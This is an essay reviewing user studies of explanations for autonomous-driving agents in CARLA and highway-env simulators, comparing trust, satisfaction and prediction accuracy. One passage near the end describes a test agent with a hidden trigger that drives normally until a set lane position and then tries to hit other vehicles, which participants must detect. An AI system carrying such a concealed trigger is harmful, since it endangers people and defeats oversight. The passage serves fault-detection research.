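A faithful explanation can still leave a person unable to predict what the car will do. When a network that has learned the stop rule stops at an empty crossing, "the light is red and the car has no emergency status" is the complete and correct reason. But a passenger who thinks this is the car's whole policy will expect it to drive on at a green light even when someone is crossing. That passenger predicts the right action in 10 of the 16 situations, the same number as someone who has read no explanation and always answers "stop".

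Simulators make this kind of failure easy to test. A researcher can show people some of the agent's decisions with explanations, ask what it will do in a new situation, and then run it to check their predictions. But researchers using driving simulators usually ask people how they feel about the car or what its priorities are, and rarely ask them to predict its next action.

### Satisfaction, trust and prediction

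Satisfaction is a person's rating of the explanation itself, such as how useful or detailed it seems. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the car, which researchers usually measure through ratings of safety, comfort or anxiety, or through the wish to take over. Of these measures, only prediction can be checked against what the car does.

An explanation can be clear and increase trust without helping people predict the car. Suppose a passenger is told that the shortcut network follows the stop rule, when it actually stops only for parked cars. The passenger may find the explanation clear and feel safe, but will predict the car wrongly in half of the 16 situations. Higher trust is therefore a good result only if the car is trustworthy.

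### Passengers in CARLA

In *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) put 39 people in a driving seat with a virtual-reality headset. A simulated car drove them around a CARLA town for about four minutes at a time, announcing what was ahead and explaining its actions.

The explanations came from a program built around a decision tree, which predicts the car's action from a description of its surroundings. If the prediction matches what the car did, the program follows the path through the tree, keeps the facts whose importance is above a threshold, and puts them into a sentence template. If the prediction is wrong, it takes the facts from CARLA's record and uses predefined rules to choose which to mention. For example, at a red light with nobody ahead, the template gives "Stopping because traffic light is red on my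 lane". The team then edited some sentences and their timing. The tree predicts the car's actions but doesn't choose them, so these sentences are closer to reference explanations than to a report of what the driving program computed.

*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) describes three rides. In one, the explanations were vague enough to hide any mistake, calling a red light a "traffic sign" and a pedestrian a "road user". The other two rides used specific explanations with planted errors. The ride with few errors used typical mistakes from published tables of recognition systems' errors, such as calling a car a van. In the ride with many errors, half the explanations were wrong, such as calling a pedestrian a cyclist or saying a green light was "switched off". Only the explanations contained errors, and the car obeyed the traffic rules throughout.

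After each ride, passengers gave ratings on seven-point scales. They could also press a button during the ride whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Explanations | Wrong explanations | Perceived safety | Anxiety | Wish to take over | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | Hidden | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 | 2.26 |
| Specific, few errors | 1 of 22 | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 | 1.64 |
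| Specific, many errors | 12 of 24 | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 | 4.90 |

Participants were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the other rides, and felt significantly less safe than on the other ride with specific explanations. Their wish to take over was stronger with many errors than with vague explanations, but the difference between the two rides with specific explanations could easily be due to chance.

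The 2023 paper covers only the first two rides and concludes that specific explanations make passengers want to take over more. It appears to describe the same experiment as the 2024 paper, because the scores are identical and its average ranks of 2.15 and 2.22 for perceived safety would be impossible if each person had ranked only two rides. The difference in passengers' desire to take over has a p-value of 0.037, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4 times in 100. The 2024 paper multiplies its p-values by three because it makes three comparisons. The same correction would raise 0.037 to 0.11, which is too weak to rely on.

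The car also took a different route for each kind of explanation. One passenger commented on aggressive driving after the vague ride and five did after the ride with many errors, so the route may account for part of the difference. There was no ride without explanations, so the experiment can't support the 2023 paper's conclusion that both kinds improve perceived safety. Passengers also didn't have to predict what the car would do.

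*What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) avoided the problem with the routes. In the study, 232 people watched short CARLA videos online. Each scene had three versions, in which the car drove identically and only its explanation changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, it gave that reason in the accurate version. In another version it blamed a cyclist, and in the third it also announced that it was merging right.

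| Measure | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Wrong explanations lowered participants' confidence in the driving even though it had not changed, which surprised the team but may have been a sensible inference. If explanations are faithful, a car that reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian has probably misperceived the scene, and next time the mistake might matter, but a mistake made by a separate program has no bearing on the driving. Participants couldn't tell which was the case, and the ratings don't show whether they were right to trust the car less. Each participant also saw the same scene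 with one right explanation and two wrong ones, which probably made the errors easier to notice than they would be in a car.

### Showing people the parts of the reward

In highway-env, researchers choose each agent's reward, so they know its priorities and can check people's answers about them. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained four highway agents with different rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the right-most lane. One agent, Fast and Furious, got 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-most lane. All four agents lost 3 points for a crash.

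Reward decomposition shows how much of each kind of reward the agent expects from an action. The network has a separate output for each kind, and the agent takes the action with the highest total:

value of an action = expected lane-change reward + expected speed reward + expected right-lane reward

An invented example with two actions shows what a person has to read from this:

| Action | Lane change | Speed | Right lane | Total |
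|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | 4 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Accelerate | 2 | 9 | 1 | 12 |

The agent moves right. These numbers are a faithful explanation because the agent uses them to choose. But a person who looks only at the largest number for moving right will conclude that the agent moved right for speed, even though speed favoured accelerating. Although the largest number is a reasonable guide to the agent's general priorities, it explains this decision poorly.

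Participants judged each agent's general priorities by saying which reward in each pair mattered more to the agent, or that neither did. They saw eight scenes per agent, chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS, a policy summary method that picks scenes where the agent's best and worst actions differ most in value, or, as a baseline, at random from the agent's driving. Two of the four groups also saw the expected rewards as bar charts. After screening, 127 people remained.

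The bars significantly improved the answers however the scenes were chosen. HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference on the highway, although it helped in a second experiment with the game Pacman. The table gives the share of correct answers to one of the harder questions, whether Fast and Furious prioritized speed or lane changes.

| Scenes | Without bars | With bars |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 | 0.44 |
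| HIGHLIGHTS | 0.26 | 0.55 |

Guessing among three answers would give 0.33, so people without the bars did no better than guessing. The groups are small, and the 95 per cent interval for the best result runs from 0.41 to 0.69.

The improvement may overstate how much the bars help, for two reasons. The groups with bars saw still images while the others saw videos, so the bars may not account for all of the difference. Septon and colleagues also acknowledge that reward decomposition may suit this task too well, because a chart of expected rewards nearly gives the answer when people are asked which reward matters most to the agent. Satisfaction and confidence did not differ between the highway groups, even though some groups understood the agents better.

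### Showing people what the car did not do

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) added videos of what would have happened if the car had acted differently. At a chosen moment, the program makes the agent take its second-best action and then lets it drive normally for several more steps. The video shows this alternative car in red, moving away from the real one.

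Participants again had to identify the priorities of three agents, which had the same rewards as three of Septon and colleagues' agents. The first study had 115 participants after exclusions, and each saw one kind of explanation.

| Explanation | People | Share correct | Satisfaction (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the agent's driving only | 27 | 0.31 | 5.40 |
| Counterfactual outcomes | 30 | 0.42 | 4.90 |
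| Reward decomposition | 31 | 0.45 | 5.06 |
| Counterfactual outcomes and reward decomposition | 27 | 0.64 | 5.29 |

The combination was significantly better than each of the others. In a second study, 49 people saw all three kinds of explanation, and the shares were nearly the same, at 0.40, 0.48 and 0.63. They always saw the combination last, so practice could have helped, but the first study didn't have that problem.

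It is less clear that either explanation helps by itself. The paper calls both better than random, but its sample question offers two answers, so guessing would score 0.50. With a third answer for "no preference", as in the earlier study, guessing would score 0.33. The two explanations together score higher than both figures.

People did not prefer the displays that best helped them predict the car. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked the counterfactual video first, although it led to the fewest correct answers, and 26 ranked the combination last. One participant found the combination too confusing. In the first study, the plain summary scored highest for satisfaction, but the differences were not significant, so the result doesn't mean that people prefer no explanation. Still, a company that chose its display by satisfaction would have had no reason to pick the one that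 helped people predict the car.

### Taking the explanation away

In both highway studies, people answered questions about agents whose explanations they had just seen, and in the second they could look back at the explanations while answering. A driver needs to apply what they learned from an explanation to new, unexplained situations. Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) tested something closer to this in *ACTER*, with a less encouraging result.

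One method searches for small changes to an agent's last few actions that would have prevented a crash, such as changing lanes two steps earlier. Sixty people studied ten highway crashes. One group saw these alternative actions, and the other saw only which action could be changed. Both groups then saw new crashes without explanations and had to say which action to change and how.

| Measure | Saw the alternative actions | Saw only which action to change |
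|---|---|---|
| Found the right action | 42.59% | 42.22% |
| Corrected it | 17.03% | 18.5% |

Each group of 30 people answered nine usable questions, so the difference in the first row is one answer out of 270. Yet the people who had seen the alternatives rated their explanations as significantly more useful, detailed and actionable, and felt more confident that they understood the agent. Added confidence without better answers does harm if it makes a driver slower to take over.

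This suggests that the benefit of counterfactual outcomes may depend on having the explanation in view. It doesn't directly contradict the earlier result for them, because the tasks differ, and explaining a crash through a chain of actions is harder than ranking two priorities. The study also had no group that saw no explanations, so it can't show whether either kind taught people anything.

Researchers have asked people to predict an agent's next action in simpler worlds. In *RACCER* (2023), a study with 153 participants, people who had seen its counterfactual explanations of agents in a grid world predicted the agents' actions correctly 76.19 per cent of the time. For driving, the main example is the CW-Net online study, in which the concept display improved people's predictions.

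No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly repeated the CARLA passenger experiment or the highway experiments. Outside driving, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) found a similar gap between how well people perform with an explanation and how much they like it. Its 20 participants more accurately answered questions about how several agents coordinate when given a new kind of summary, but their ratings showed only a limited preference for it.

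*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) also uses the highway simulator, and lets people search for the behaviour they want to see. A user picks a start, an end and a condition from menus, for example "begins in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4", and the program finds matching clips. Forty people with no training in logic took a test on reading and writing such queries. About 90 per cent answered correctly on four of the six questions, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. This shows that they understood the tool, but the test did not measure how well they understood the agent.

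The same paper also describes a test that would be hard to run with a real car. The agent drives normally until it is in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then tries to hit other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students had to find the trigger, eight by searching and five by watching a fixed set of clips. Groups this small are useful for seeing how people look for a fault, but too small for deciding which tool is better.

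### No danger and plenty of time

None of these participants were in danger, and few were under time pressure. An online survey respondent can study a bar chart for a minute, whereas a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres every second. The CARLA passengers had a more realistic ride, but they knew they were wearing a headset, and they could not take control. They rated their "wish to take over" after the ride, and these ratings might not match what they would do with a working brake pedal.

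A simulator can show every participant the same scene. Omeiza and colleagues did not let participants take over the driving for this reason, since a passenger who braked would see a different ride from then on. Repeating the scene is an advantage when a study changes nothing except the explanation, as Kaufman and colleagues did, because the comparison between explanations is then fair even if participants are calmer than they would be on the road.

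That reply holds only if danger and time pressure affect every explanation equally, and they may not. The combination that did best on the highway also gave people the most to read, and half of those who compared it with the alternatives liked it least. A driver with two seconds to look might do better with a single phrase.

Experimenters can add some of the missing pressure. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025) describes a driving-simulator study in which participants are told to be ready to take control at any time and are given an incentive to take crashes seriously. In a highway experiment, experimenters could similarly show each explanation for only two seconds, freeze every participant's simulation at the same moment, and ask what the car will do next. Everyone would still see the same scene, and the ranking of the explanations might change.
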